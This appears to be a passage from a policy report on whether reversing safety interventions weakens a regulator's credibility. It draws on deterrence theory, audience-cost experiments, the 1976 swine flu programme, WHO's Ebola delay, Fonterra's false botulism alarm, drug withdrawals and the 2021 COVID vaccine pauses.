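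In a War on the Rocks article for general readers, the two researchers cited similar findings elsewhere, including one that governments making concessions to separatist rebels are more likely to face further challenges than those that hold firm. A critic replied in the same magazine, agreeing that a state's record probably influences its adversaries but denying that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another.

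Press's findings conflict less with those of Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo than the titles suggest. Press studied how leaders judge a threat once a crisis is under way, while Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo studied who starts one. The statistics support a narrower version of Schelling's argument, in which a retreat mostly encourages the party that benefited from it and others with a very similar dispute. If that carries over to safety regulation, a food company will learn more about a regulator's resolve from a reversed food recall than from a reversed drug ban.

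### The Syrian red line

In August 2012, President Barack Obama warned that the use of chemical weapons in Syria's civil war would cross a "red line". The following April, American intelligence agencies concluded, with varying degrees of confidence, that Syrian forces had used the nerve agent sarin. The administration asked for further investigation. Brookings' *Mr. Obama, Don't Draw That Line* argued that the ultimatum now seemed like an empty threat, and reported that Representative Mike Rogers and other opponents of the president feared Iran and North Korea would draw the wrong lessons.

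Press and Jennifer Lind, a colleague at Dartmouth College, disagreed. Dartmouth's *Red Lines and Red Herrings* (2013) summarises an article in which they wrote that it "strains credulity" to think that North Korea's leader would treat American reluctance over Syria as permission to conquer South Korea. In a longer extract in The American Conservative, they argued that someone trying to predict whether the United States would defend South Korea would look at an alliance more than sixty years old and at America's growing concern with East Asia.

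A much larger sarin attack followed in August 2013. Obama asked Congress to approve a military strike, then put the plan aside when Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons under a deal between the United States and Russia. While the strike was still under debate, Menon (2013) pointed out in the Los Angeles Times that, contrary to what hawks feared, Iranian leaders might conclude that a president who had let one red line go would be under greater pressure to enforce the next, especially with a nuclear bomb at stake.

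People disagreed about whose reputation was at risk. Hunter's *US Credibility Requires More than Enforcing Red Lines on Syria* quotes Obama as saying in Stockholm that "my credibility is not on the line"; he said the international community's was. The finding that a country keeps its reputation when its leader changes suggests that foreign governments would have blamed the United States whatever Obama thought.

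The Syrian case can't settle the argument between Schelling and Press, because nobody knows what Iran or North Korea would have done after an American strike. It is also unclear whether Obama backed down. He faced a reluctant Congress and didn't use force, which looks like giving in to pressure, but he obtained a promise to surrender the weapons that the warning was about, which looks more like a threat that worked. He had also never said how much evidence would count as crossing the line, so waiting for an investigation looked prudent to some and evasive to others. A regulator who makes a similarly vague promise to act on "serious safety concerns" is likely to have the same trouble.

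### The price of backing down at home

In 1994 the political scientist James Fearon proposed that leaders who make a public threat and then drop it face "audience costs", meaning that their own citizens punish them with lower approval or lost votes. Such a penalty would make threats more believable, because foreign governments know that bluffing would hurt the leader at home.

Audience costs are hard to find in historical records. Leaders who expect a heavy penalty for backing down avoid making threats they might have to drop, so the heaviest penalties seldom occur. Michael Tomz (2007) avoided this problem with a survey experiment in which Americans read about a country invading its neighbour. In one version, the president said from the start that the United States would stay out. In another, the president threatened to intervene and then did nothing. No troops went in either case, so any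 difference in approval measures the effect of the broken threat. Approval was 16 percentage points lower when the president broke the threat, and 72% of respondents said they disapproved because the president had said one thing and done another.

Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2012) told some respondents that the president had dropped a threat after receiving new information. Of these, 39% approved of the president, compared with 33% of those who read about a president who had never made a threat. The difference could be due to chance, so the safest reading is that new information removed the approval penalty for backing down.

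Levy and colleagues, whose experiment on broken promises came up earlier, asked whether people dislike weakness in particular or inconsistency in general. In *Backing Out Or Backing In?*, they divided 2,226 Americans, recruited online in the summer of 2014, into six groups. Besides the president who "backs out" by threatening force and not using it, they invented one who "backs in" by promising to stay out and then sending troops. These are the shares who approved:

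| What the president did | No reason given | After new information |
|---|---|---|
| Promised to stay out and stayed out | 51% | not tested |
| Threatened force, then stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| Threatened force and used it | 53% | not tested |
| Promised to stay out, then used force | 41% | 51% |

The president lost 22 points for backing out of a threat and 12 for backing in after promising to stay out, so people punish inconsistency in both directions, but punish a dropped threat more. With new information, the president who dropped a threat did 14 points better than one who had never made it. Levy and colleagues found the difference between backing out and backing in puzzling. One explanation they suggest is that a president making a threat names the event that will trigger action, so a failure to act is easy to spot, whereas people hear a promise to stay out as a promise to stay out for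 now. People might be similarly lenient about the reversal of a safety order described as temporary from the start, though the experiment didn't test that.

Voters can forgive a leader for changing course and still expect other countries to take the next threat less seriously. In the same survey, the share of people who thought other countries would be unlikely to believe future American threats and promises rose by more than 30 points after either kind of reversal. When a president had backed out of a threat, citing new information did more to restore the image of competence than to restore perceived credibility. When a president had backed into a conflict, it improved perceived credibility only modestly.

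Leaders may not need much of a reason to be forgiven for backing down. *Is There a Trump Effect?* (2019), a survey experiment, compared Donald Trump, Barack Obama and an unnamed president. Both named presidents reduced the penalty by saying, without giving evidence, that backing down was in America's interest, and even Democrats accepted this from Trump. A company deciding whether to fight a recall has lawyers and engineers to examine the regulator's reasons, and they may be harder to satisfy than survey respondents.

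Participants in the study by Levy and colleagues were younger, better educated and more often male than Americans generally, and they judged a fictional president minutes after reading a short story. The story ended before readers could learn whether the decision had turned out well. The penalty for inconsistency also depends on the public having wanted consistency, and many safety orders are unpopular. People who have gone six months without a popular medicine, for example, may be delighted when the regulator gives in.

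### What a company learns from one reversal

Economists can model when a retreat should change an opponent's mind. David Kreps and Robert Wilson (1982) analysed a chain store that faces a series of possible competitors. A few stores will start a price war with any competitor. Most would rather share the market, but competitors can't tell which kind of store they face. Even a store that would rather share therefore has reason to fight early competitors, so that later ones will think it always fights and stay away. Near the end, few competitors are left to deter, so the store stops fighting.

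A regulator and the companies it oversees can play a similar game. Suppose a company under a closure order would gain 10, in millions of pounds, say, if its resistance got the order lifted. Resisting costs 3 in legal fees and lobbying. A soft regulator gives in to pressure with probability 0.8. A firm regulator lifts an order only if evidence shows that the plant is safe, which happens with probability 0.2 whether or not anyone resists. If the company thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the regulator is firm, resistance is worth:

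(1 − 0.7) × 0.8 × 10 = 2.4

This is less than the cost of 3, so the company complies.

Now suppose that another company, with more at stake, fights its own closure, and the regulator lifts that order without explaining why. Soft regulators do this four times as often as firm ones. The chance that this one is firm falls to:

(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.14 / 0.38 ≈ 0.37

Resistance is now worth about 5, well above its cost, and the company that would have complied calls its lawyers.

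| What the company has seen | Chance that the regulator is firm | Value of resisting | Does it pay at a cost of 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.70 | 2.4 | No |
| One unexplained reversal | 0.37 | 5.1 | Yes |
| One unexplained reversal, then an order upheld under pressure | 0.70 | 2.4 | No |
| One reversal on evidence that the company can check | 0.70 | 2.4 | No |

The last row assumes that soft regulators are as ready as firm ones to reopen a plant that tests have cleared, so lifting the order in that case doesn't change the company's belief about which type it faces. Including these reversals in the rest of the calculation lowers the value of resistance, because some orders would have ended without it. If a soft regulator lifts 20% of orders on evidence and another 60% under pressure, resistance is worth 1.8 before the unexplained reversal and 3.8 after it, so the company still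 switches from complying to fighting.

If soft regulators cite new evidence whenever they back down, and the company can't check it, the company's belief in the regulator's resolve falls to 0.37, the same as if the regulator had said nothing.

In the example, upholding one order under pressure repairs the damage from one reversal, though this result depends on the numbers chosen. The repair is difficult in practice because the company now thinks the order is worth fighting. A strong reputation also gives some protection. If the company had started out 95% sure that the regulator was firm, one unexplained reversal would have lowered this only to 83%, and resisting would still not have been worthwhile. A second would have lowered it to 54%, enough to make resisting worthwhile.

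The calculation treats the soft regulator's habits as fixed, which Kreps and Wilson would not. A soft regulator who expects to issue many more orders has a reason to stand firm now, like the chain store that starts a price war it doesn't want. This makes early reversals rarer, and more damaging when they happen. A regulator who cares about reputation may also keep a plant closed after evidence clears it, if the evidence is too technical for outsiders to follow, because reopening would look like weakness. An unnecessary closure or ban does more harm than an excessive price war, because it keeps people out of work or patients without a drug, with no benefit to safety.

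### When everyone knows the intervener means well

People can doubt an intervener's resolve even if nobody is hiding anything. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977) described time inconsistency, in which the best plan to announce today is no longer the best plan to carry out later. In one of their examples, a government doesn't want people to build on a flood plain, so it says that it won't pay for flood defences. But once the houses are up, protecting them is better than letting them flood. People foresee this and build anyway, and the government pays for the defences.

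Schelling had noticed the same difficulty in nuclear threats. Soviet leaders might expect an American government to reconsider at the last moment and offer them what Schelling's children called "one more chance".

A closure order has the flood-plain problem whenever the harm from keeping it in force accumulates. A regulator may sincerely intend to keep a factory shut until the owner replaces a faulty valve. Two months later, the owner has spent nothing on the valve, 400 people are out of work and the town's shops are failing. Letting the factory run at half speed with the old valve may now be the kindest option. An owner who expected this would have had little reason to order the valve.

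Unlike in the Kreps and Wilson game, the reversal here teaches the owner nothing, because the owner already knew what the regulator would do. The order lacked credibility even before the regulator lifted it. A government that blames its weak position on one notorious reversal may be mistaking a symptom for the cause. Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments do better to follow fixed rules than to choose the best action each time. But a rule with no escape clause would keep the factory shut even after the owner had fitted a new valve.

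### How far threats resemble shutdowns

Someone who makes a deterrent threat hopes never to carry it out, but a safety intervener has usually already acted, for example by shutting down a plant or withdrawing a product from sale. The closest match to a deterrent threat is a promise about future action, such as an AI company's commitment to pause if a model proves dangerous.

A shutdown is more like what Schelling called "compellence", which means pressure intended to make someone do something. He observed that such pressure often has to continue until the other side acts, so whoever applies it must be able to bear it for that long. A deterrent threat can work for decades without being carried out, whereas a shutdown does more damage every day it continues, and the owner can see the regulator losing patience.

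Schelling also argued that a threat works only if it comes with an assurance. "One more step and I shoot" gives people a reason to stand still only if they believe the speaker won't shoot them anyway. He had learned this at home. When he hinted to one of his children that bad behaviour might make him angry, another would point out that "Daddy's mad already", which left the first child with nothing to gain by behaving.

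When a regulator reopens a building because the owner has replaced the wiring, it honours the implied promise that repairs will end the closure. Keeping the building shut might look resolute, but owners who expect a closure to continue whatever they do have no reason to make repairs. Schelling thought such assurances were hard to prove in advance except through a long record of honouring them. Regulators build that record by lifting orders after repairs, so these reversals should strengthen their credibility.

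A safety order rests partly on a factual claim that can turn out to be wrong, so an intervener can reverse one without yielding to pressure. Schelling's warning about lost resolve applies only if the intervener did yield, or if outsiders wrongly suspect that it did. The warning is no reason to keep an order in force after the danger has passed, unless the intervener can't convince anyone that it has.

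Press's argument applies to safety regulation at least as well as Schelling's. When a company receives an order, the agency's legal powers and the strength of its evidence will often matter more than its history. If a factory is leaking gas and an inspector at the gate can cut off the power, the owner has little to gain from studying how the agency handled a labelling dispute five years ago. A manufacturer has much more reason to study that history when a test result is ambiguous and the agency has politely requested a voluntary recall.

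## How a criticised intervention makes the intervener slower to act again

A false alarm can also make officials slower to intervene again. When they intervene and the danger never appears, newspapers and politicians blame them for the cost, and one of them may lose their job. The next official who faces a similar decision has seen this happen, and so asks for another round of tests or waits to see whether another country acts first. The rules are the same, but officials now need more evidence before they intervene.

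Some invented numbers show how blame raises the threshold. Suppose a precaution costs 10 and would prevent a loss of 100 if the danger is real. An official who thinks only of the public should act when the chance of danger is above 10%. If a false alarm also brings the official 20 in blame, acting makes sense only when the chance of danger, *p*, satisfies:

100*p* > 10 + 20(1 − *p*)

This holds when *p* is above 25%. An official who expects the same blame after a successful intervention, which can look like a false alarm, will wait until *p* is above 30%.

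Blame for missing a real danger makes the intervener quicker to act, but it has to be severe to offset the blame for false alarms. If interventions draw blame only when they are false alarms, a miss would have to bring 180 in blame, nine times as much as a false alarm, to restore the original 10% threshold.

### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

In February 1976, scientists at the US Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that some sick army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, had a swine flu virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. It had spread to more than 200 recruits, but investigators found no cases outside the base. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006), co-written by David Sencer, the CDC's director at the time, explains why there was pressure to decide quickly. Manufacturers grew vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and had just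 finished that year's supply. Once they slaughtered the roosters, as they usually did, they could not start again for months.

On March 13, Sencer recommended vaccinating the whole country, arguing in a memo that the government could tolerate unnecessary spending better than unnecessary deaths. President Gerald Ford announced the programme later that month, and Congress provided $135 million. The aim was to vaccinate everyone before December, but children did not respond to a single dose, and manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the government agreed to cover them against injury claims.

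Vaccinations against swine flu began on October 1, 1976. Three elderly people soon died after being vaccinated at the same clinic, and the press covered the deaths heavily, although investigators found no evidence that the vaccine had caused them. Doctors then began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, which often causes paralysis and sometimes kills, among vaccinated people. If swine flu had been spreading, the vaccine's protection would have far outweighed this risk. But nobody could find any swine flu, and officials suspended the programme on December 16. It had vaccinated more than 40 million people in about ten weeks, and the pandemic officials had feared never came.

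After Ford lost the November election, the decision about what to do next fell to the new health secretary, Joseph Califano. At the end of January, a different strain of flu broke out in a Miami nursing home. On February 7, 1977, Califano lifted the suspension for people at high risk. He also dismissed Sencer, partly because of swine flu and partly because his department thought Sencer's more than ten years running the CDC were long enough. Sencer was still associated with swine flu when he died 34 years later. *Official known for '76 swine flu fiasco has died* (Stobbe, 2011) credited him with a variety of campaigns against disease, but its headline mentioned only swine flu.

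### "Which evidence would make us alter course to what?"

Califano asked two Harvard academics, the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg, to work out what had gone wrong. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), they rejected the popular suspicion that Ford had acted for electoral reasons. They blamed specialists who were too confident in theories based on little evidence, and officials who committed to more than they needed to at the time.

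Their last chapter, *Reflections*, explains how this happened. Sencer had combined two decisions in one memo: whether to make the vaccine and whether to inject it. Because of the roosters, the first had a tight deadline, but the second did not. Ford could have ordered the vaccine in March and waited, but he announced mass vaccination without conditions, and months without a single new case gave him no grounds to reconsider. His advisers kept telling him that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown. Sencer and his superior, Theodore Cooper, were proud of having refused to estimate it.

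Alexander, one of Sencer's scientific advisers, had asked him what evidence would make them change the plan, and what they would change it to. Neustadt and Fineberg thought officials should publicly answer that question and list all the plan's assumptions before acting. For swine flu, they suggested an automatic trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Vaccinations would start without a new argument if that outbreak came; otherwise, the vaccine would stay in storage and nobody would have to admit a mistake.

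Sencer and Millar write that the decision not to wait came from a fear that flu would spread faster than anyone could organise vaccinations. State officials who had doubted the programme told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and carried out vaccinations within two months of a new outbreak. That looks optimistic, because vaccinating 200 million people at the pace of autumn 1976 would have taken about ten months, though people would surely have queued more eagerly if a deadly virus had been in the news. Waiting for a trigger would have avoided most of the harm from the vaccine, but vaccination would have started later if the pandemic had come.

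Neustadt and Fineberg found that the officials involved were still distressed more than a year later. They also predicted that critics would accuse the CDC of crying wolf when it next proposed something new in preventive medicine. The prediction came true almost at once, but the CDC's staff had not become timid. According to *The Swine Flu Affair*, by November 1977 they and colleagues at other agencies had drafted a plan for yearly flu vaccinations that could have covered a quarter of the population. A mild strain called Russian flu then gave them a reason to press for it.

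Resistance came from outside the CDC. Califano cut the high-risk group from 66 million people to 42 million, and budget officials wanted a still smaller programme. Some members of a congressional subcommittee scoffed at a plan "from the same folks who brought us swine flu". By March 1978, neither responsible subcommittee had approved a bill. Califano's caution was reasonable for a mild virus that mainly threatened the old and the sick, and it is hard to say how much of it came from the trouble with the 1976 swine flu programme. Sencer never accepted that he had been too hasty. Thirty years later, he and Millar still argued that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake.

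### From H1N1 to Ebola

On April 25, 2009, Margaret Chan, the director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO), declared a new strain of swine flu, H1N1, a "public health emergency of international concern". It was the first use of the WHO's formal international alarm. The virus proved no more severe than seasonal flu. Critics accused the WHO of frightening people needlessly, and many of the experts advising Chan turned out to have links to vaccine manufacturers. Inside Story describes an article by two Canadian doctors, who complained that the WHO had dropped severity from its definition of a pandemic shortly before the virus appeared.

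Fineberg chaired the committee that reviewed the WHO's conduct during the H1N1 pandemic. Saez (2011) reported in *Committee Nears Final Review Of WHO Performance On H1N1 Pandemic* that the committee's preliminary report cleared the organisation of wrongdoing. The final version, WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), made 15 recommendations, including a $100 million crisis fund and an emergency health workforce, neither of which governments provided. These proposals would have made it easier to respond to the next outbreak. If WHO officials became more reluctant to declare emergencies, they were probably reacting more to the public criticism than to the review.

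The WHO announced an Ebola outbreak in Guinea on March 23, 2014. Its director-general, Margaret Chan, did not declare an emergency until August 8, when nearly 1,000 people had died. The outbreak eventually killed more than 11,000. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), a group of outside experts the WHO asked to review its response, called the delay unjustifiable. It listed more than a dozen causes, including the earlier criticism of the WHO over H1N1.

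The panel's account is the best evidence that the criticism mattered, because the panel had interviewed senior WHO staff. But it cites no witness or document for the point and doesn't say how much weight the point deserves. Other writers have been less careful. Reporting on the panel's findings, CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal, described the WHO as "smarting from criticism" when it failed to act, and in that sentence mentioned no other motive for the late declaration. *Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses*, a study of the outbreak in Liberia, attributes the hesitation to a retreat from practical disease control, which it says the H1N1 overreaction had hastened. But that retreat began in 2006, three years before H1N1.

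In March 2015 the Associated Press published internal WHO messages about the Ebola outbreak (CBS News, *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show*). On June 4, 2014, a WHO scientist told Sylvie Briand, who ran the department for pandemic and epidemic diseases, that senior staff in Africa had proposed declaring an emergency. Briand replied that it wouldn't help control the epidemic and might hurt the countries involved. Six days later, she and other officials warned Margaret Chan, the WHO's director-general, that a declaration "could be seen as a hostile act". Officials also worried about how a declaration would affect the pilgrimage to Mecca. The WHO denied that politics had played any part (Associated Press, *WHO denies politics swayed Ebola emergency declaration*, 2015).

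None of the messages quoted in the report gives H1N1 as a reason for waiting. This is only moderate evidence against the claim, because the Associated Press quoted only some of the messages, and few officials would write to a colleague that they were afraid of looking foolish again. A bad experience can also shape people's judgement without coming up in their discussions, as Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo argued about the Falklands.

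### Other reasons for the delay

Most experts expected the 2014 Ebola outbreak to die out on its own. In *Between Securitisation and Neglect*, Honigsbaum (2017) used the leaked documents and interviews to show that by then specialists regarded Ebola as a disease of remote forests that basic hygiene could contain. All earlier outbreaks combined had caused about 2,200 infections. An experienced American specialist came home from Guinea in May believing that cases had peaked.

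The figures seemed to support this belief. Guinea's health ministry reported only confirmed cases, and new infections seemed to slow during April and May. In Sierra Leone, a US company tested more than 160 samples and found no Ebola, so the president declared the country free of it. *Learning from Ebola Virus* (Kekulé, 2015) argues that the most fatal mistake of the early epidemic was that the WHO accepted this without checking it. *Epidemic Failure* reports that a UN panel also concluded that the WHO and others had misjudged the scale of the threat.

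But mistaken optimism explains the WHO's delay in April and May better than in June and July, when cases were rising fast and its staff were asking for an emergency declaration. By then, fear of harming the affected countries seems a better explanation. That fear had some basis. After Ebola spread, more than 40 countries imposed travel or trade restrictions that the WHO had not recommended. The WHO was also short of people and money. It was dealing with polio and MERS, a dangerous new respiratory disease, and its outbreak department had shrunk by about a fifth in 2013. Its rules also provided no alert short of a full emergency, which might have seemed less hostile.

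A second independent panel, in *Will Ebola change the game?* (Moon, Sridhar and colleagues, 2015), recommended giving the power to declare emergencies to a standing committee that governments could not easily influence. Such a committee might help whichever explanation is right, since its members would share any blame for a false alarm.

In May 2014, a month before Briand advised against an Ebola declaration, Chan declared the international spread of polio an emergency. The criticism over H1N1 had therefore not stopped her from declaring emergencies, which counts against the idea that it had made the WHO generally timid. However, even a nervous director-general could have made the polio declaration, because it was unlikely to look like a false alarm. Honigsbaum also points out that the WHO had a long-running campaign to eradicate polio and a vaccine to offer, and had neither for Ebola.

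### Timidity or learning

Officials who ask for more evidence after a false alarm may be right to do so. Neustadt and Fineberg estimate that the swine flu vaccine caused about one death for every two million people vaccinated, which was a reason for more caution even without hostile press coverage. Officials are being timid only if fear of blame leads them to ask for more evidence than the facts justify.

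Researchers could separate the effect of blame from that of learning by comparing officials who made the same mistake, only some of whom were publicly criticised. Both groups would have had the same chance to learn about the hazard, so if the criticised officials were slower to act the next time, blame would be the likely reason. There is only one WHO, so researchers cannot make this comparison for Ebola.

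Whether such caution is justified depends partly on whether the lesson fits the new case. The WHO learned from H1N1 that a new flu virus can spread around the world and still be mild. That was a good reason to wait for evidence of severity before declaring an emergency over another flu, but not over Ebola, which had killed about two thirds of the people known to have caught it. If officials delayed the Ebola declaration because H1N1 had made them doubt the danger, they were being timid. But the WHO had also learned from H1N1 that governments ignore its recommendations after a declaration, so it had a legitimate reason to worry about border closures in 2014.

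In late July a traveller carried Ebola by air to Nigeria, which was new evidence of international spread. On July 30 the head of Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity treating many of the patients, urged Chan in person to declare an emergency. By then the evidence was stronger and waiting had become more embarrassing than acting, so the timing of the eventual decision doesn't show which of these changes prompted it.

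Two cases can show that this kind of damage is possible, but not how common or how large it is. They are also famous because they went badly, whereas few people write about an agency that was criticised and still acted promptly the next time. In the American case, the staff of the criticised agency pressed ahead. In the WHO case, the memory of H1N1 probably made some officials more hesitant, but there is little evidence that it changed the date of the declaration.

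Alexander's question would have made the WHO's delay easier to judge. Suppose officials had written in April 2014 that they would declare an emergency if Ebola was spreading in three countries at once. Ebola was doing so by June, so anyone who still wanted to wait would have had to explain what they had learned since April.

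## Medicines, vaccines and foods that were withdrawn and returned

When a regulator pauses a vaccine and later allows it again, the public hears a warning and then an all-clear. People who keep avoiding the vaccine still believe the warning despite the all-clear, so their avoidance doesn't show that they have stopped trusting warnings. A cry-wolf effect would appear in how people respond the next time the same regulator pauses something. Researchers have mostly measured lost confidence in the product, and sometimes trust in the regulator, but have hardly studied the response to the next pause.

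### A contamination that never happened

In early August 2013 Fonterra, the cooperative behind nearly 90% of New Zealand's dairy production, announced that 38 tonnes of its whey protein concentrate might contain the bacterium that causes botulism. Tests by the company and a government research institute had suggested that it did. Manufacturers recalled infant formula and sports drinks across several countries, and Russia and Sri Lanka imposed bans, according to the law firm Marler Clark. Three weeks later, two American laboratories found that the whey instead contained a harmless related bacterium that spoils food (Government Inquiry, *Report on New Zealand's Dairy Food Safety Regulatory System*).

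Fonterra's 2013 dairy recall was expensive, and it was reversed because the botulism scare behind it proved false. The French company Danone, which had recalled formula in eight countries, expected to lose more than half a billion dollars in sales, NZ Herald reported. Fonterra's chief executive, Theo Spierings, still defended the recall on the day of the all-clear, according to NZ Herald's *Fonterra botulism crisis was false alarm* (2013). A court later fined Fonterra $300,000 over the events that led to the scare. The Western Producer's *New Zealand government, Fonterra ill-prepared for 2013 dairy recall* (2014) reported that a government inquiry found neither the company nor the government had been ready for a recall.

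*The trade impacts of a food scare* (Stojkov, Noy and Sağlam, 2016) estimates the scare's effect on trade by comparing New Zealand's exports with those of a "synthetic" New Zealand, a weighted mix of countries the scare hadn't touched. The mix represents what New Zealand would have exported without the scare. Exports of the suspect products fell at first, but exports of other dairy products, which made up the vast majority of the trade, had no significant lasting decline. More than a year later, infant formula exports had partly recovered, while whey exports were still lower than they would otherwise have been.

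Foreign buyers therefore didn't conclude that all New Zealand dairy was unsafe, but they did avoid the one product that tests had cleared. National totals can also hide losses among small firms, and an NZ Herald column reported that the scare had shut some small exporters out of China. Nearly two years later, Danone's New Zealand subsidiary was still recovering from the recall, and its 2014 accounts included the cost of changing ingredient suppliers, according to the U.S. Dairy Export Council. It is hard to say what the change of suppliers shows about false alarms, because Fonterra had both made the whey and raised the alarm. A customer might have left because of the poor testing, the disruption or a lingering fear of the whey.

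When the all-clear came, Victoria University of Wellington's *Fonterra's false alarm shows danger of 'crying wolf'* reported the views of several academics. One of them, the marketing lecturer Hongzhi Gao, thought bad publicity had spread so widely overseas that New Zealand would have to work to get the official findings to its customers. If Gao was right, the danger was almost the opposite of crying wolf, because foreign customers still believed the alarm. Trade figures can't show whether those customers would have taken Fonterra's next alarm seriously.

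### Drugs that came back with their dangers

Some products return even though everyone agrees that they are dangerous. The makers of natalizumab (Tysabri), a multiple sclerosis drug, stopped selling it in February 2005, three months after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it, because patients in clinical trials had developed a brain infection called PML. Investigators eventually counted three cases, two of them fatal, among about 3,000 trial patients, or roughly one in 1,000. In June 2006 the FDA allowed sales to resume, but doctors, patients and infusion centres all had to join a monitoring programme.

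More patients developed PML after the drug returned, yet it stayed on the market, and its sales later passed $1 billion a year. The new cases didn't discredit the FDA's decision as they would have discredited a claim that the drug was safe. The agency had warned of PML and roughly estimated the risk, much as the salt experiment's decision aid stated the chance of frost, so doctors and patients could decide whether the benefit was worth it.

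Alosetron, sold as Lotronex, treats irritable bowel syndrome in women. Its maker withdrew it in November 2000, nine months after approval, because some patients had suffered severe constipation or a loss of blood flow to the bowel, and some had died. Patients for whom nothing else had worked campaigned to get it back. In June 2002 the FDA allowed its return for women with severe symptoms. Doctors had to enrol in a programme, and patients had to sign an agreement acknowledging the risks.

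Far fewer people took alosetron after its return than before, but this is weak evidence about trust, because the restrictions were meant to reduce its use. The role of pressure is also harder to judge than in the earlier example of shopkeepers who wanted their building reopened. Critics saw the FDA as giving way to a company and its customers, but the patients also knew how badly they lived without the drug, and the FDA needed that information. A regulator that responds to such pressure may be correcting a mistake about a drug's benefits.

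Apparently no one surveyed trust in the FDA before and after either return. Natalizumab's sales do show that a drug can remain commercially viable after a withdrawal of more than a year.

### The vaccine pauses of 2021

Researchers studied two COVID-19 vaccine pauses much more closely. In March 2021 most European governments stopped using the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine after reports of rare blood clots. On March 18 the European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, said the benefits outweighed the risk, and most of those governments resumed using the vaccine within days. On April 13 American agencies recommended pausing the Johnson & Johnson vaccine while they investigated six cases of clots. They ended the pause ten days later, after an advisory committee compared the expected clots with the hospital admissions and deaths the vaccine would prevent.

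These reversals fall between Fonterra's and natalizumab's. In Europe, the all-clear at first seemed to disprove the danger, because the EMA had said that clots were no more common among vaccinated people than in the general population. But within weeks, many countries had restricted the AstraZeneca vaccine to older people. In the American case, officials accepted from the start that the danger was probably real and very small.

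Confidence in the Johnson & Johnson vaccine dropped quickly when its use was paused and only partly recovered. According to YouGov, 52% of Americans considered it safe just before the pause, 37% just after the announcement and 45% by mid-May. *KFF COVID-19 Vaccine Monitor* (Hamel, Lopes and colleagues, 2021), a survey conducted during and after the pause, found that 46% were at least somewhat confident that the Johnson & Johnson vaccine was safe, compared with 69% each for the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines.

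Its use fell even further. Americans received nearly 3 million doses in the week before the pause and fewer than 650,000 in the week ending May 25, according to the Reuters story *J&J vaccine drive stalls out in US after safety pause*. Demand for other vaccines was also falling by then, but more slowly. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* records that the committee had modelled the effects of resuming vaccination with the product at half the earlier rate, but by late May the actual rate was less than a quarter of the earlier one.

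These comparisons can't separate the effect of the pause from the effect of the clots that caused it. News of the clots would have frightened some people even if the agencies had done nothing. Europe offers a better test, because some governments paused and others didn't. Jain and Lorgelly (2022), in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, compared 19 countries that paused with 9 that carried on. They used difference-in-differences, which measures how the gap between the two groups changed after one of them paused. The share of people with a first AstraZeneca dose was about half a percentage point higher where governments had paused, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

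The vaccine did badly everywhere, which suggests that the clots hurt it more than the pauses did. This is uncertain for two reasons. People in countries that kept using the vaccine could read about pauses in neighbouring countries, which may have worried them nearly as much as a pause at home. Doses were also scarce that spring, so if one person refused a dose and the next in the queue accepted it, uptake would stay the same even if confidence had fallen. Jain and Lorgelly allowed for each country's supplies, but that adjustment doesn't measure how many people refused a dose.

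Only one of the studies isolates the moment of reversal. *Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions?* (Albanese, Fallucchi and Verheyden, 2022) uses time-stamped survey answers from Luxembourg and nearby regions to compare people who answered shortly before the EMA's 5pm press conference on March 18 with those who answered shortly after it. Willingness to take a COVID-19 vaccine rose from about a third to about four fifths.

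The size of the jump, nearly 50 points, is hard to trust because it rests on about 130 people close to the cutoff, and the margin of error runs from 21 points to 83. The direction is more believable, since willingness had been dropping fast in the days before. The study also doesn't show whether people responded to the EMA's evidence or to 15 governments restarting within hours. Still, it is the most direct evidence here on lifting an intervention, and it suggests that confidence was restored.

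Officials feared that doubts about one vaccine would spread to others, but most US studies found little sign that they did. Northwestern University's *Attitudes toward vaccination more favorable after J&J vaccine pause* (2021) describes an April 2021 survey of more than 18,750 people by a team from four universities. The share in the two groups most enthusiastic about vaccination was 70% before the Johnson & Johnson pause, 69% during it and 70% after. A follow-up analysis, the COVID States Project's *Update on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause*, reached the same conclusion. *Effect of the suspension of the J&J COVID-19 vaccine on vaccine hesitancy* (Hsieh, Rak and colleagues, 2022) found no change in the trend in hesitancy in Census Bureau surveys, though people who were already hesitant worried more about safety.

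Both of those data sets ended on April 26, three days after the agencies lifted the pause. The first team also re-interviewed 1,143 unvaccinated people between April 17 and 19, while the pause was still in force. These studies are good evidence that the pause did little harm to vaccination in general, but weak evidence about the effects of lifting it.

Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome*, followed opinion for longer, until May 13, by tracking the share of unvaccinated people who were hesitant or opposed. That share rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and 0.4 points a day during it, then levelled off. Some rise was likely anyway, because willing people were getting vaccinated and leaving the group. The study had no comparison country without a pause, so the levelling off may have been unrelated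 to the all-clear.

The pause appears much more damaging when people are asked directly about its effect. In the same project, Salmon and colleagues found that 43% of unvaccinated respondents said information about the pause made them less willing to take the Pfizer or Moderna vaccines, nearly as many as the 48% who said so about Johnson & Johnson's. Yet Hamel and colleagues found that only 7% of unvaccinated people said the news of the clots had put them off every COVID-19 vaccine. Salmon and colleagues had just given their respondents a description of the clots, which may have prompted worry. Some respondents who had never wanted a vaccine probably also cited the pause as a reason.

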